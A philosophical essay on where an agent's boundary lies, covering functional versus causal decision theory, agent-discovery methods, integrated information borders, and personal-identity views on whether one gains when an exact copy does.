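Soares begins with a person who has tossed a quantum coin and covered it with his hand. On Soares's understanding of quantum mechanics, looking at the coin will split this person into one who sees heads and one who sees tails. Soares says that before the person looks, there is no fact about which of the two he is, even if the coin is heavily biased towards heads.

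Soares guesses, with some confidence, that copies in different places are similar. Suppose two identical bodies are in rooms so alike that they make the same observations. Someone who knew every physical fact about both rooms would find no further fact that made only one of the bodies "you". Both are you until they observe something different and become two people. If the rooms are ten light years apart and you raise your arm, an arm goes up in each room because you are in both. On this account, Carlsmith's system is in both places and writes on both whiteboards itself, rather than controlling something far away.

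Exact copies of a whole person are hard to find, but Soares thinks that Ruth needs only another instance of her decision algorithm in order to cooperate. That algorithm is much smaller than she is. Her memories and moods affect what she would doodle on a whiteboard, but they needn't affect how she responds to a simple table of payoffs. A creature with a completely different life might work through the same table in the same way.

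Soares imagines a predictor who can't foresee what anyone will draw but can easily tell who will take one box. Such a predictor has worked through a person's decision algorithm without reproducing the person. Soares therefore says that his decision algorithm controls what comes after each of its instances, some of which are earlier than he is, and that he does not control the past himself. He compares himself to a long calculation. Suppose someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets based on the answer. Later, someone else tests whether 1331 is prime, and the test includes the same division. It would be odd to say that this longer calculation caused the bet.

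Carlsmith replied that he expected to go on feeling the magic, because he identifies with his whole self. If a squid-person ten light-years away ran his algorithm, he would feel that he controlled something else very far away. Soares answered with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but one who goes after it alone gets nothing and would have done better to catch a hare. If he and Carlsmith played this game across a room, they would both do the same short calculation and go after the stag, and neither would control the other. If somebody then offered them a bonus for drawing identical pictures that would make a child laugh, they would fail, because their pictures would depend on all the ways they differ.

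Carlsmith also asked whether a person controls the output of his own algorithm. Soares thinks the algorithm controls him instead, since he cannot make it take both boxes however hard he tries. He would call a decision his own when it draws on many details about him in particular. He accepts that the distinction is less clear for people who are still unsure which decision theory to follow. Their decisions draw on many more such details, so for them "I decide" and "my algorithm decides" mean nearly the same thing.

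Given that concession, the further Ruth's influence extends, the less it belongs to her in particular. If she reduces the twins' dilemma to its payoffs, a great many distant creatures may make the choice the same way, but little of what makes her Ruth is involved. If she agonizes over it, thinking about her sister and her last quarrel with a neighbour, the choice is fully hers, but probably nobody else is making it that way.

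Carlsmith makes a similar observation in his essay. His sense of control is strongest when the copy would match him whatever he did, for whatever reason. An imperfect copy would soon stop matching him if the two were just playing around. But it might still match him when real money was at stake, and in that case he would cooperate, even if he had a blue hat and the copy had a red one.

Soares's account implies that an exact copy of Ruth in identical surroundings is Ruth herself, and so is neither her benefactor nor a part of her. It also implies that the squid-person shares a part with Ruth, but is neither Ruth nor a part of her.

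Soares allows that the dispute may come down to how one defines "you", though he thinks his definition is the best way to make sense of the word when people can have copies. It doesn't suit every purpose. One reader pointed out that reasoning from evidence often involves counting observers. In an infinite universe, there are brains just like Ruth's that have watched a fair die land on six a hundred times in a row. Ruth should still conclude that her own die is loaded. To do so, she has to treat the brains watching fair dice and the brains watching loaded dice as different observers, and judge that she is more likely to be one of the second group. Another reader accepted that a copy would be him for the purpose of making decisions, but not that he would survive if someone killed him and put the copy in his place. (Whether Ruth should *care* about her copies is a separate question.)

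### A body that does not know which body it is

A causalist can try to explain one-boxing while still holding that an agent is a single body. Scott Aaronson and Andrew Critch have made suggestions of this kind. If Newcomb's predictor simulates Ruth in enough detail, Ruth cannot tell whether she is the real woman or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

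In Carlsmith's calculation, Ruth thinks she is equally likely to be either version, both versions care only about how much money the real Ruth gets, and she is 99% sure that either version would take one box. By the causal formula, taking one box is then worth $995,005 and taking both is worth $495,505.

But the simulated Ruth may care only about herself. If the predictor will switch her off as soon as she chooses, the money is no use to her. Then only the possibility that Ruth is real affects the comparison, and taking both boxes is $500 better. The suggestion doesn't help with the twins' dilemma either. Ruth might be unsure which of two bodies is hers, but by causal reasoning, defecting gets more for whichever body is hers. Giving the twins hats of different colours would remove even this uncertainty. Carlsmith concludes that uncertainty about who one is cannot rescue CDT. A physicalist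 who wants selfish twins to cooperate has to give them another decision theory, such as EDT.

### Genetic decision theory

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for FDT is that its followers get more utility. One critic replies that this comparison is meaningless in the twins' dilemma, because FDT and CDT disagree there only about what an agent is.

The critic starts from Scott Garrabrant's classification of agents by whether they intervene or condition, whether they are updateless, and whether they take themselves to be physical things or algorithms. On this classification, FDT is updateless CDT for an agent that takes itself to be an algorithm. Since being updateless makes no difference in the twins' dilemma, FDT and CDT must disagree there because of what the agent takes itself to be.

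A causalist defects because she takes Ruth and Vera to be two bodies. She would cooperate if she believed they were one algorithm acting in two rooms. So the two theories address different problems, and it makes no sense to ask which does better. The critic compares them to two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure and suffering matter but disagree about which creatures are conscious. The utilitarians would often recommend different acts, but we couldn't learn anything about ethics from that.

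To show how little the better payoff proves, the critic invents *genetic decision theory*, which treats people with the same genes as the same agent. Identical twins who follow this theory cooperate, because each thinks she is choosing for both. They each get 3 units, while twins who follow CDT each get 1. But nobody would take this as a reason to think that identical twins are a single agent.

The natural reply is that identical twins often choose differently. Suppose that Vera is only Ruth's genetic twin, and has a 60% chance of cooperating whatever Ruth does. Genetic decision theory leads Ruth to expect 3 units if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, but she would actually average 1.8 if she cooperated and 3.4 if she defected. If Vera followed another theory and always defected, Ruth would still cooperate and get nothing.

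The critic agrees that the genetic account is bad, but because it gets the facts about twins wrong. The critic thinks the argument between the physicalist and algorithmic accounts should also be about considerations like accuracy, not about who leaves with more money.

Predictive accuracy doesn't seem to settle that argument, though. If Vera is an exact copy, the algorithmic account correctly predicts what Ruth will get from each choice. A physicalist who follows EDT predicts the same, by treating Vera as a separate person who is certain to do as Ruth does. Even a causalist can make these predictions, but denies that Ruth should base her choice on them. An experiment with copies could refute genetic decision theory, but the other views would all predict the same result.

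One reader suggested letting the theories compete in a simulated world, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod did with programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the winner would depend on how often each kind of problem came up. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a problem in which followers of FDT do worse than causalists. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

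Suppose that life without children is worth 50 to him, life with children 10, and never existing 0. If FDT recommended against children, his father would probably have had none, so let his chance of existing in that case be 10%. The expected utility if FDT outputs "no children" is then 5. If FDT recommends children, he exists and gets 10, so he has children if he follows FDT. A causalist takes his own existence for granted, has no children and gets 50.

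One of Schwarz's readers objected that if every son must choose as his father did, the story leads to an endless regress of fathers. Schwarz replied that he meant only that a son probably chooses as his father did. The advice is still odd for a man to follow. If the agent is an algorithm, having children gives it instances in the next generation. But the man already exists, so following the advice only makes his life worse.

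Schwarz also asks why FDT requires such a sweeping supposition. The man could instead suppose that he is the *kind of person* who would have no children. That is an ordinary possibility, unlike a change in the output of a mathematical function, and it needn't imply anything about his father. The agent could then also be a single person. But Ruth could likewise suppose that she was a cooperative kind of person without supposing anything about Vera, and she would lose her reason to cooperate.

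### Reasons to regard oneself as an algorithm

People often support the algorithmic account with the intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. One sceptic points out that this intuition is not enough to establish the account, since a physicalist who follows EDT also cooperates.

A different argument from a supporter is that only the algorithmic account seems to make the consequences of a choice well defined. An AI system that knows its own source code can reason about what follows logically from that code outputting a certain act. Even a superintelligent system could not know every detail of itself as a physical object, so it couldn't reason about its body in the same way. The supporter admitted that this doesn't help humans, who don't know their source code, and that it raises some suspicion about the whole approach. The sceptic replied that "decision" may just be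 a vague concept. Ruth can ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to cooperate, without an exact description of her brain or her algorithm.

Another supporter argued that the algorithmic account is more general because algorithms can simulate anything physical. But people use the account to draw specific conclusions, such as that Ruth should leave the thousand dollars when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. As the sceptic says, those conclusions depend on the further claim that it makes sense for Ruth to regard herself as an algorithm, not just as the body carrying it out.

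The same supporter argued that if there are only finitely many ways to arrange the matter in a human body, an infinite universe will probably contain exact duplicates of Ruth, and it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them is her. This argument appears to assume that a duplicate is the same person, which the sceptic doesn't accept. It also gives no special support to the view that she is an algorithm, because the duplicates would share her physical structure too.

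The sceptic is more worried about where the algorithmic account leads. If Ruth is a body, she is in one world and can learn facts about it, but if she is an algorithm, she might think of herself as also having instances in worlds that aren't real, and choose her policy partly for its results there. Some people extend this to mathematics, so that she might follow a policy that ignores even the fact that the first digit of pi is odd. The sceptic finds this bizarre, and suspects that algorithms are only a way of describing what physical things do with their inputs.

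Another critic objects that only the brains and computers that run an algorithm can make things happen, because the algorithm itself is a mathematical object. Soares could reply that when he says an algorithm controls events, he means this as shorthand for a claim about many physical things that work in the same way. But then he needs a way to tell which things those are.

### Which algorithm does a body run?

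MacAskill argues that often there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If people in the foreign country use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same in either case. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor has run Ruth's algorithm, and therefore what Ruth should do under FDT, depends on how one chooses to interpret the predictor's symbols.

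He adds that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process carries out very many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to pair its states with the steps of a calculation. Part of the American economy might happen to carry out Ruth's decision procedure. If it did, she could not suppose that her procedure had a different output without also supposing that the economy was different.

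One reply is that only differences relevant to the problem count. If a simulation of Ruth prints "deux boîtes" where Ruth would say "two boxes", it is still running the same algorithm for the purposes of Newcomb's problem. This seems a good answer to the calculator example. Ruth wants to know whether the box would be full if she took only that box, and the answer doesn't depend on what anyone calls the predictor's symbols. But the answer now depends on what else would be different if Ruth's output were different, rather than on a prior fact about which algorithm the predictor has run. FDT's supporters don't yet know how to work out in general what else would be different. They would surely say that the economy would be the same, but they cannot derive this from the theory.

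Abram Demski, who defends FDT, thinks that there must be facts about which computations a physical thing carries out, because facts about suffering seem to depend on them. He considers an account of computation unsatisfactory if it implies that everything computes everything. This argument will persuade only people who already believe that minds are computations.

MacAskill also complains that FDT makes tiny physical differences matter too much. Suppose that a gene gives people a tendency to take one box and, by some mindless process, also puts money in the box. Under FDT, Ruth should take both boxes. Suppose instead that an agent examines the gene, predicts what Ruth will do and fills the box accordingly. FDT's supporters would presumably say that she should take one box. If we gradually make the mindless process more like the agent, the right choice under FDT must suddenly change at some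 point.

Several defenders of FDT replied that the right choice often changes suddenly. If one hotel raises its price a penny at a time, a single penny will eventually make a traveller switch to another. But at that point the traveller finds the two hotels almost equally good. The same would be true of Ruth's options if resemblance between algorithms were a matter of degree, or if she were unsure whether the process was running hers. But if two algorithms are either the same or not, and she can tell which, a minute change in the process could change the expected utility of taking one box by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

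Schwarz raises a related problem about how much of the algorithm Ruth should suppose to be different. FDT might recommend one act in the twins' dilemma and another in some unrelated problem. When Ruth supposes a different output for the dilemma, can she keep the other output fixed? If she can't, she might choose an act in the dilemma because of what a different act would achieve in the other problem. If she can, she is identifying herself with a procedure's answer to one problem rather than with a general procedure for making decisions.

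### What the parties know about each other

Vladimir Nesov gives a reason to think of the agent as an algorithm, and his reason doesn't depend on who gets the better payoff. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he points out that an agent's policy can determine which of its instances exist. He imagines distant rooms numbered 1 to 5, where copies of an agent write a whole number on a blackboard. A room is occupied only if its number is within 1 of the number the agent's policy is to write. If the policy is to write 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied. If the policy is to write 7, all five rooms are empty. It is hard to describe this as one occupant controlling the others, because whether there are any occupants depends on the policy. Nesov thinks it makes more sense to say that an algorithm acts through whichever occupants there are.

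He then asks which algorithm that is. An agent can lose control of some of its instances by thinking too much. For example, a predictor with little time might be able to work through a quick decision but not a year-long one. Some decisions may even determine which algorithm the same body runs later.

In another discussion, Nesov suggests that it is a mistake to look for "the" decision algorithm of an agent. The less an algorithm takes for granted, the more agents can share it, but one that takes very little for granted would have to consider too many possible situations to reach a decision in time. The best compromise depends on which agents are trying to coordinate, so Nesov would draw the boundary around their *common knowledge* of each other, meaning what they all know, all know that they all know, and so on. From this they can construct a shared decision algorithm, which he calls an *adjudicator*,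 and each agent can give it some influence over its actions.

Ruth and Vera know almost everything about how each other thinks, so their adjudicator could settle nearly any question. Ruth and Omar might share only some arithmetic and the idea of a fair exchange, so theirs could settle very little. Neither adjudicator belongs to either party. Nesov also argues that agents can have *some* common knowledge much more easily than common knowledge of the whole algorithm each follows. That makes his proposal more promising for strangers than a search for algorithms that happen to match.

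It is less clear how agents who have never been in contact could have common knowledge. Ruth may guess that Omar understands fair exchange, but she also has to know that he knows that she understands it, and so on, and each further guess makes the chain less certain. The proposal doesn't get rid of individual agents either. Ruth could share one adjudicator with Vera and another with Omar, and the two might recommend incompatible acts. Something would have to decide how much influence to give each adjudicator, and the obvious candidate is Ruth herself, including everything about her that the adjudicators leave out.

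## Where a causal graph puts an agent's boundary

No known experiment would settle which algorithm a body runs. Causal graphs look more promising because each arrow is a claim about what would happen if somebody intervened. If researchers could identify agents by intervening and observing what changes, they could also test whether an agent ever includes something its actions cannot affect.

### Finding a mouse by experiment

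In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a method of this kind, based on the idea that an agent would act differently if it knew that its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

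Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so 25% of the time it slips the opposite way. Its resulting position is X. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. Arrows run from D to X and from X to U. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

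Each node also has a mechanism node, as in the graphs that MacDermott and colleagues used to compare decision theories. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is how slippery the floor is, and Ũ is how likely the cheese is to be on each side. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, the mouse will start going left, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. The mouse will also change direction if the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, so there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃. The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter moved the cheese just once, after the mouse had settled on a rule, the mouse would go the wrong way.

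The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about only one of them for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues use two tests to find out which. The first is whether the mouse still responds to a mechanism when the corresponding node no longer affects any other node. If the mouse's position made no difference to whether it got cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so the arrow from X̃ fails. The cheese node already affects nothing else in the graph, so the arrow from Ũ passes. The second test is whether the mouse stops responding when its choice no longer affects anything. If the floor carried the mouse to a random square whatever it chose, it would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese was, so the arrow from Ũ passes this test too. An arrow that passes both tests is a *terminal edge*.

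Two algorithms then identify the agents. The first draws an edge from X to Y if changing X changes Y while all the other variables are held fixed. It also finds the terminal edges. The second labels a node a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Every other node is a chance node. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, either directly or through other mechanisms. In the mouse's graph, D is a decision, U is a utility, and both belong to the mouse.

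But the cheese is the mouse's goal, not part of its body. Likewise, if the method assigned a distant payoff to Ruth, that would show she was aiming at the payoff without showing that it was part of her.

In other cases, the method makes an agent larger than the object one began with. A thermostat would not adapt if somebody altered the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They take the same view of most systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning, because only the training process adapts to the effects of the system's actions.

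### A payoff the act cannot reach

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms give the right labels under five assumptions. One assumption requires, in part, that each decision can affect some utility of the agent who makes it. They then describe a case with two agents, A and B, that breaks this assumption. A's decision affects only B's utility, while B's decision affects both utilities.

For example, suppose Ruth orders Vera's lunch, which is either beef or fish. Vera has to open a bottle of wine before she knows which is coming, and she wants red with beef and white with fish. Ruth gets a glass of whatever Vera opens, and she only wants it to be red.

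```
Ruth's order --> Vera's utility <-- Vera's wine --> Ruth's utility
```

No directed path leads from Ruth's order to Ruth's utility, because today's order cannot change which bottle Vera has opened. But Vera knows Ruth's habits. If Ruth always orders beef, Vera opens red, and if Ruth always orders fish, Vera opens white. Once the graph includes the mechanism nodes, it therefore contains another path:

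```
Ruth's rule --> Vera's rule --> Vera's wine --> Ruth's utility
```

Suppose an experimenter tells Ruth that all the red wine has turned to vinegar. If she were using her habits to influence Vera, she would switch to fish. But Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent plays a best response, meaning a rule that does best for that agent given the rules the others follow. Given Vera's rule, Ruth gets the same wine whether she orders beef or fish, so she is indifferent. Kenton and colleagues also assume that an indifferent agent always picks the same option, so that random switches don't look like adaptation. Ruth therefore keeps ordering what she ordered before. No terminal edge enters the mechanism of her decision or leaves the mechanism of her utility, so the second algorithm labels her decision and utility nodes as chance. It correctly identifies Vera as an agent, because her wine affects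 her own utility.

Kenton and colleagues consider the labels for Ruth's nodes mistaken. They ask which agents learn to influence their utility through their decision rules, and how to extend the second algorithm to cover such agents. Dropping the assumption about best responses might not be enough, because the experimenter tests Ruth while holding Vera's rule fixed. If Ruth knows this, she has no reason to keep up a habit in order to influence Vera. The test could then fail to identify even a scheming Ruth as an agent.

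The method can also miss part of what an agent wants. Suppose that beef costs Ruth $1 more than fish, and that a glass of red is worth $5 to her. On any given day, ordering fish saves her a dollar and doesn't change which wine Vera opens. If Ruth always plays a best response, she always orders fish, Vera always opens white, and Ruth is $4 a day worse off than if she habitually ordered beef. The second algorithm now labels her order as a decision, but saving money appears to be her only goal. Experiments of this kind would also miss a wish for the oceans of another galaxy to be full of life.

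Kenton and colleagues call Ruth's part of the graph "disconnected" in a narrow sense. For each agent, they draw a smaller graph of only that agent's decisions and utilities, and join a decision to a utility if a directed path leads from one to the other. Ruth's order and utility are not joined in this smaller graph. In the full graph, her order still affects Vera, and a chain of arrows links her order to her utility if one ignores the arrows' direction. Ruth's utility is also a disconnected node relative to her *decision* in the sense used for the sealed rooms, since no directed path links the two in either direction. It is not a disconnected node relative to her *rule*, because the path through Vera's rule reaches it.

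That path is causal, since Vera learned Ruth's habits by watching her. An updateless causal decision theorist, who chooses rules rather than single acts, would order beef for the same reason she would take one box in Newcomb's problem. If Vera lived in a galaxy where she could learn nothing about Ruth, only a logical-causal model, the kind FDT uses, would have an arrow between their rules. So in this example, Ruth's *act* cannot affect the payoff, but her habits can.

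In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond define an agent relative to a utility function and a conception of rationality, such as best response. A mechanism counts as an agent if it always follows a rule that this conception permits. Given Vera's rule, every rule is a best response for Ruth, so she is an agent however she orders. But a rock is also an agent relative to a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between some contexts, and Ruth's doesn't. She might adapt under another conception of rationality, but the paper leaves the effects of different decision theories to future work.

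A commenter on a forum post about *Discovering Agents* doubts that modellers can separate variables from mechanisms so sharply. People can change a policy in response to a single event, and others who know this will take it into account. If one order of fish made Vera suspect that Ruth's habits had changed, today's order would affect tomorrow's wine, and Ruth would have an ordinary causal reason to order beef. The objection seems right for people who have lunch together every day, but it doesn't apply to a single decision that the other party will never hear about.

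### Causal borders

We can look for an agent's boundary in its causal structure as well as in its goals. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) suggest defining an agent as an open physical system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and can perform acts that originate within it. They think integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, could identify both the borders and the acts.

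To calculate a system's integrated information, Φ, one cuts the system in two, so that one part no longer influences the other, and measures how much this changes the way the system constrains its own past and future states. Φ is the smallest change that any such cut makes. If Φ is greater than zero, the system is more than a collection of separate parts, as *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) explains. A causal border surrounds a group of elements whose Φ is a local maximum, which roughly means that adding or removing a few elements would lower it.

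Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, applied the theory to a simple model of how a yeast cell divides. The model has nine elements, each either on or off. One of them, SK, sends signals to the rest but receives none back, so it is not part of any integrated system. In the final state of the cycle, the other eight have a Φ of 0.431, higher than that of any smaller group. They also form a local maximum of Φ in each of the eight states of the cycle for which Φ can be calculated.

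The researchers then examined a version of the network that keeps only the connections it needs to go through the same cycle, and found that its Φ as a whole is zero. So two networks can do the same job but have different borders. Someone who thinks of an agent as an algorithm might say that both networks carry out the same procedure, but the theory distinguishes them by how their parts affect each other.

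Such a boundary could never include a causally separate node. *On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) proves that a system made of two independent parts has zero integrated information (Φ), because cutting the system between them removes no influence. If Ruth and Vera are in different galaxies, their two brains together therefore have a Φ of zero, however similar the brains are. The calculation starts by treating every earlier state of the system as equally likely, which removes any correlation the brains owe to a shared past.

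For two things to be part of the same agent, each must affect the other, though the influence can be indirect. A benefactor who sent Ruth money but was never affected by her would be outside her borders, just as SK is outside the network's. In one example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), six units in a ring form a single system, although each affects only the next. If Ruth wrote to Vera, Vera to Omar and Omar to Ruth, they would also form a ring. But the theory excludes a larger system if a smaller one inside it is more strongly integrated, and an occasional letter is a weak link compared with what goes on inside each person's head. *System Integrated Information* (2022) uses the term "fault lines" for divisions that lower a system's integration.

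The borders the theory identifies sometimes differ from those a biologist would draw. In the yeast model, they depend on the network's state. When only SK is active, the only local maximum is a group of six elements. Marshall and colleagues say a fuller model might show that the cell's membrane is a helpful background condition rather than part of the cell's causal system. They haven't tested this, because the calculation takes too much computing power and nobody has a detailed enough model of a whole cell.

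The part of the definition about where acts originate doesn't help Vera either. Juel and colleagues evolved simulated creatures that catch or avoid falling blocks, and traced the causes of their movements back through up to 15 time steps. Creatures with one sensor relied more on internal causes than creatures that did the same task with two, so acts can come from within to different degrees. But the tracing follows causal arrows backwards, so Vera's thoughts could not appear among the causes of Ruth's tick, however closely the two women's choices matched.

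### Boundaries that can move

Some things cross a physical border without being acts or observations. Ruth's hair collides with air molecules, but nobody would say she acts on each molecule or observes it. People also draw the border in different places at different times. A driver may think of the car as part of herself until she gets out.

One proposal defines an agent by what it steers far away, meaning many intermediate steps away in the causal graph. If nearby effects counted, a rock would be an agent, since one could say that it wants to do whatever it does. Someone planning a party, by contrast, steers an event many steps removed from her present acts. The proposal has difficulty with incompetent agents, which steer badly and may look much like rocks.

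Most details are lost along a long causal path, and only a short summary reaches the far end. When Ruth writes a party invitation by hand, the guest learns the date and place but not how she held the pen. The summary is the same at her fingertips, on the card and in the postbox. If we define her acts as the contents of this summary, they stay the same whether or not we count the pen as part of her. The same applies to her observations, which are the summaries that reach her from far away. We can therefore move the boundary a long way without changing which agent we are talking about.

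The boundary can't move anywhere at all. A boundary around a completely different part of the world may well pick out a different agent. More importantly, the boundary moves along causal paths, and there is no causal path from Ruth to a planet that no signal from her will ever reach. No summary of her acts arrives there, so this proposal gives no reason to extend her boundary to that planet.

Supporters compare this sort of steering to an array of small antennas. No single antenna sends a strong signal very far, but when one controller drives them all, their waves combine into a beam. Twins in different galaxies are a little like this, since their shared way of reasoning coordinates what they do. But the antennas are wired to their controller and their waves reach the same target, while the twins have no such causal connection. When Ruth and Vera each seed an ocean, their work adds up only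 for someone who cares about the total. Some people would still count agents who trade acausally as parts of one collective agent, but they have to accept shared or predicted reasoning in place of a causal connection.

### The boundary as a choice

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that it makes no sense to ask whether something is an agent without first choosing a frame. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own acts, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. A frame settles what counts as meeting each condition. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can be part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. Whether something has a goal also depends on the frame. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees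 could count as having the goal of doing so.

Abel and colleagues' argument about the source of action relies on a point that Kenton and colleagues make about their own method, which is that how it classifies a variable depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct readings. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out the readings instead.

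The choice of variables can also change how many agents there are, even when the situation being modelled stays the same. Kenton and colleagues describe a human and a robot that share one utility, and their second algorithm mistakenly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. The same thing could happen to Ruth and Vera if they lived in different galaxies and both wanted as many living oceans as possible. If the modeller draws one node for the total number of oceans, both women's rules adapt to its mechanism, and the algorithm treats them as one agent. With a separate node for each galaxy, each woman adapts only to what her own actions can affect, so there are two agents.

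Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention that one could prefer whichever best predicts or explains behaviour. Prediction would rule out many silly frames, but it wouldn't settle whether perfect twins are one agent or two, since both descriptions predict the same ticks.

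Even so, some frames are better than others. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include a variable only if it is clear how to measure it and intervene on it. A single node for "what both twins do" fails this test once the twins are in different galaxies, because nobody could set it. It might have passed earlier, because in Carlsmith's example of two identical AI systems, engineers could have changed the program before the authorities copied it and took the copy away. If the engineers would have written a different program for different payoffs, then they, the program and both copies could count together as one agent, as the thermostat and its designers do. This seems the best case for putting two causally separate things inside one boundary, but it depends on their common origin, so it doesn't apply to Ruth and Omar, who have none.

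Abel and colleagues note that moving an agent's boundary can change which policy is best. In the twins' dilemma, if we draw the boundary around Ruth alone and hold Vera's choice fixed, the best policy is to defect. If we draw it around both women and add up their payoffs, the best policy is for both to cooperate, for a total of 6 instead of 5 or 2. If the boundary is a matter of choice, Ruth can't defend cooperating just by choosing the larger one, since she could as easily choose the smaller one and defect. She needs a further reason, either to care about what Vera gets or to think that her own choice settles Vera's.

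## Self-interest when an agent has copies

Even if Ruth's choice settles Vera's, Ruth doesn't necessarily gain when Vera does. The idea that she gains seems most plausible if Vera is an exact copy of her. Suppose a machine scans Ruth while she sleeps and builds a second woman who is the same atom for atom. One wakes in room A in the original body, and the other in room B. Both remember Ruth's childhood and expect to go home to Ruth's house. If somebody gives the woman in room B $1,000, is that good for the woman in room A, or only for someone very like her?

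### What matters in survival

Philosophers have mostly approached this as a question about survival, asking which future person's pain one has a special reason to dread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) compares the main answers. On the psychological view, a later person is Ruth if that person, and nobody else, is psychologically continuous with her. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of direct connections, such as remembering what she did, carrying out her intentions and keeping her beliefs and character.

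The words "and nobody else" are there because of one of Derek Parfit's cases. A man is one of triplets, and his two brothers have suffered irreversible brain damage. Either half of his own brain could do the work of the whole, so a surgeon puts one half into each brother. Both patients wake with the man's memories and plans. They can't both be him, because they would then be the same person as each other, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. He seems not to have survived. But this is very different from an ordinary death, since almost everything he could want from survival has happened twice. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, however many people they lead to, rather than identity.

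If Parfit is right, then *before* the scan Ruth has as much reason to look forward to money that goes to room B as to money that goes to room A. It is less clear how the two women should feel about each other once they wake. Neither will remember what the other does after that or carry out the other's new plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that psychological connections can also hold between people who are alive at the same time. Two people may share beliefs and character, and even memories if the memories have a common cause. By that standard the women are very closely connected when they wake, and they become a little less so every day.

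Parfit's view supports concern for copies made from Ruth much better than concern for distant duplicates. Defenders of the psychological view usually say that a memory connects someone to an experience only if the experience *caused* the memory in the right sort of way. If a woman on a planet that nothing from Earth has ever reached happened to be exactly like Ruth, she would seem to remember Ruth's childhood, but that childhood would not have caused her memories, so she would only resemble Ruth.

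David Lewis, who also defended defecting against one's twin, tried to keep the idea that identity matters. On his account, people have parts spread out in time as well as in space. Just as two roads can share a stretch before they divide, two people shared a single body until the surgeon separated them, and both survive the operation. On this view, there were also two women before the scan, and any thought about "me" before that night belonged to both. The woman in room B has never been the woman in room A, so the $1,000 that B receives goes to someone other than A.

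The usual objection to Lewis is about very long lives. If people lived for a thousand years, Ruth at nine hundred would be the same person she is now, but would share almost none of her present memories or wants. Ruth would now find it hard to care about that woman as she cares about herself next week. This suggests that she cares about psychological connection rather than identity, which usually accompanies it.

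On the bodily view, which Eric Olson defends, Ruth is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal does. So the woman in room A is Ruth, and the woman in room B is a newcomer with misleading memories. Most people find this view hard to accept when they imagine a surgeon moving their own cerebrum into another body, because they expect to go with their thoughts. Olson can reply that self-concern depends on psychology even though identity depends on the animal. In that case, even someone who accepts the bodily view may care about the money in room B as if it were her own. Ruth can't decide what to want from any of these accounts of what she is without a further claim about which relation deserves her concern.

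### Death and reward

Soares's claim that "you" refers to every exact instance of a person led to a long dispute among his readers. One reader, who didn't expect to survive being replaced by a copy, said that if someone built a copy of him in a room identical to his, his picture of the world would contain two people, and only one would be made of the same matter as he was a second earlier.

A defender of Soares's view asked a reader what he would think if he learned that the whole universe is destroyed and recreated many times a second. The reader said this would probably be very sad. The defender found that hard to believe, since nobody's experience would be any different, just as characters in a film can't notice the gaps between its frames. The defender argued that people feel they continue from moment to moment because they have memories, and the copy has the same memories. The defender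 concluded that someone about to be copied should expect both copies' experiences and shouldn't mind which copy gets a reward.

The defender agreed that this conclusion applies only until something different happens to each copy. So a woman who accepts all this before the scan might, after she wakes, prefer the money to come to her own room without contradicting herself.

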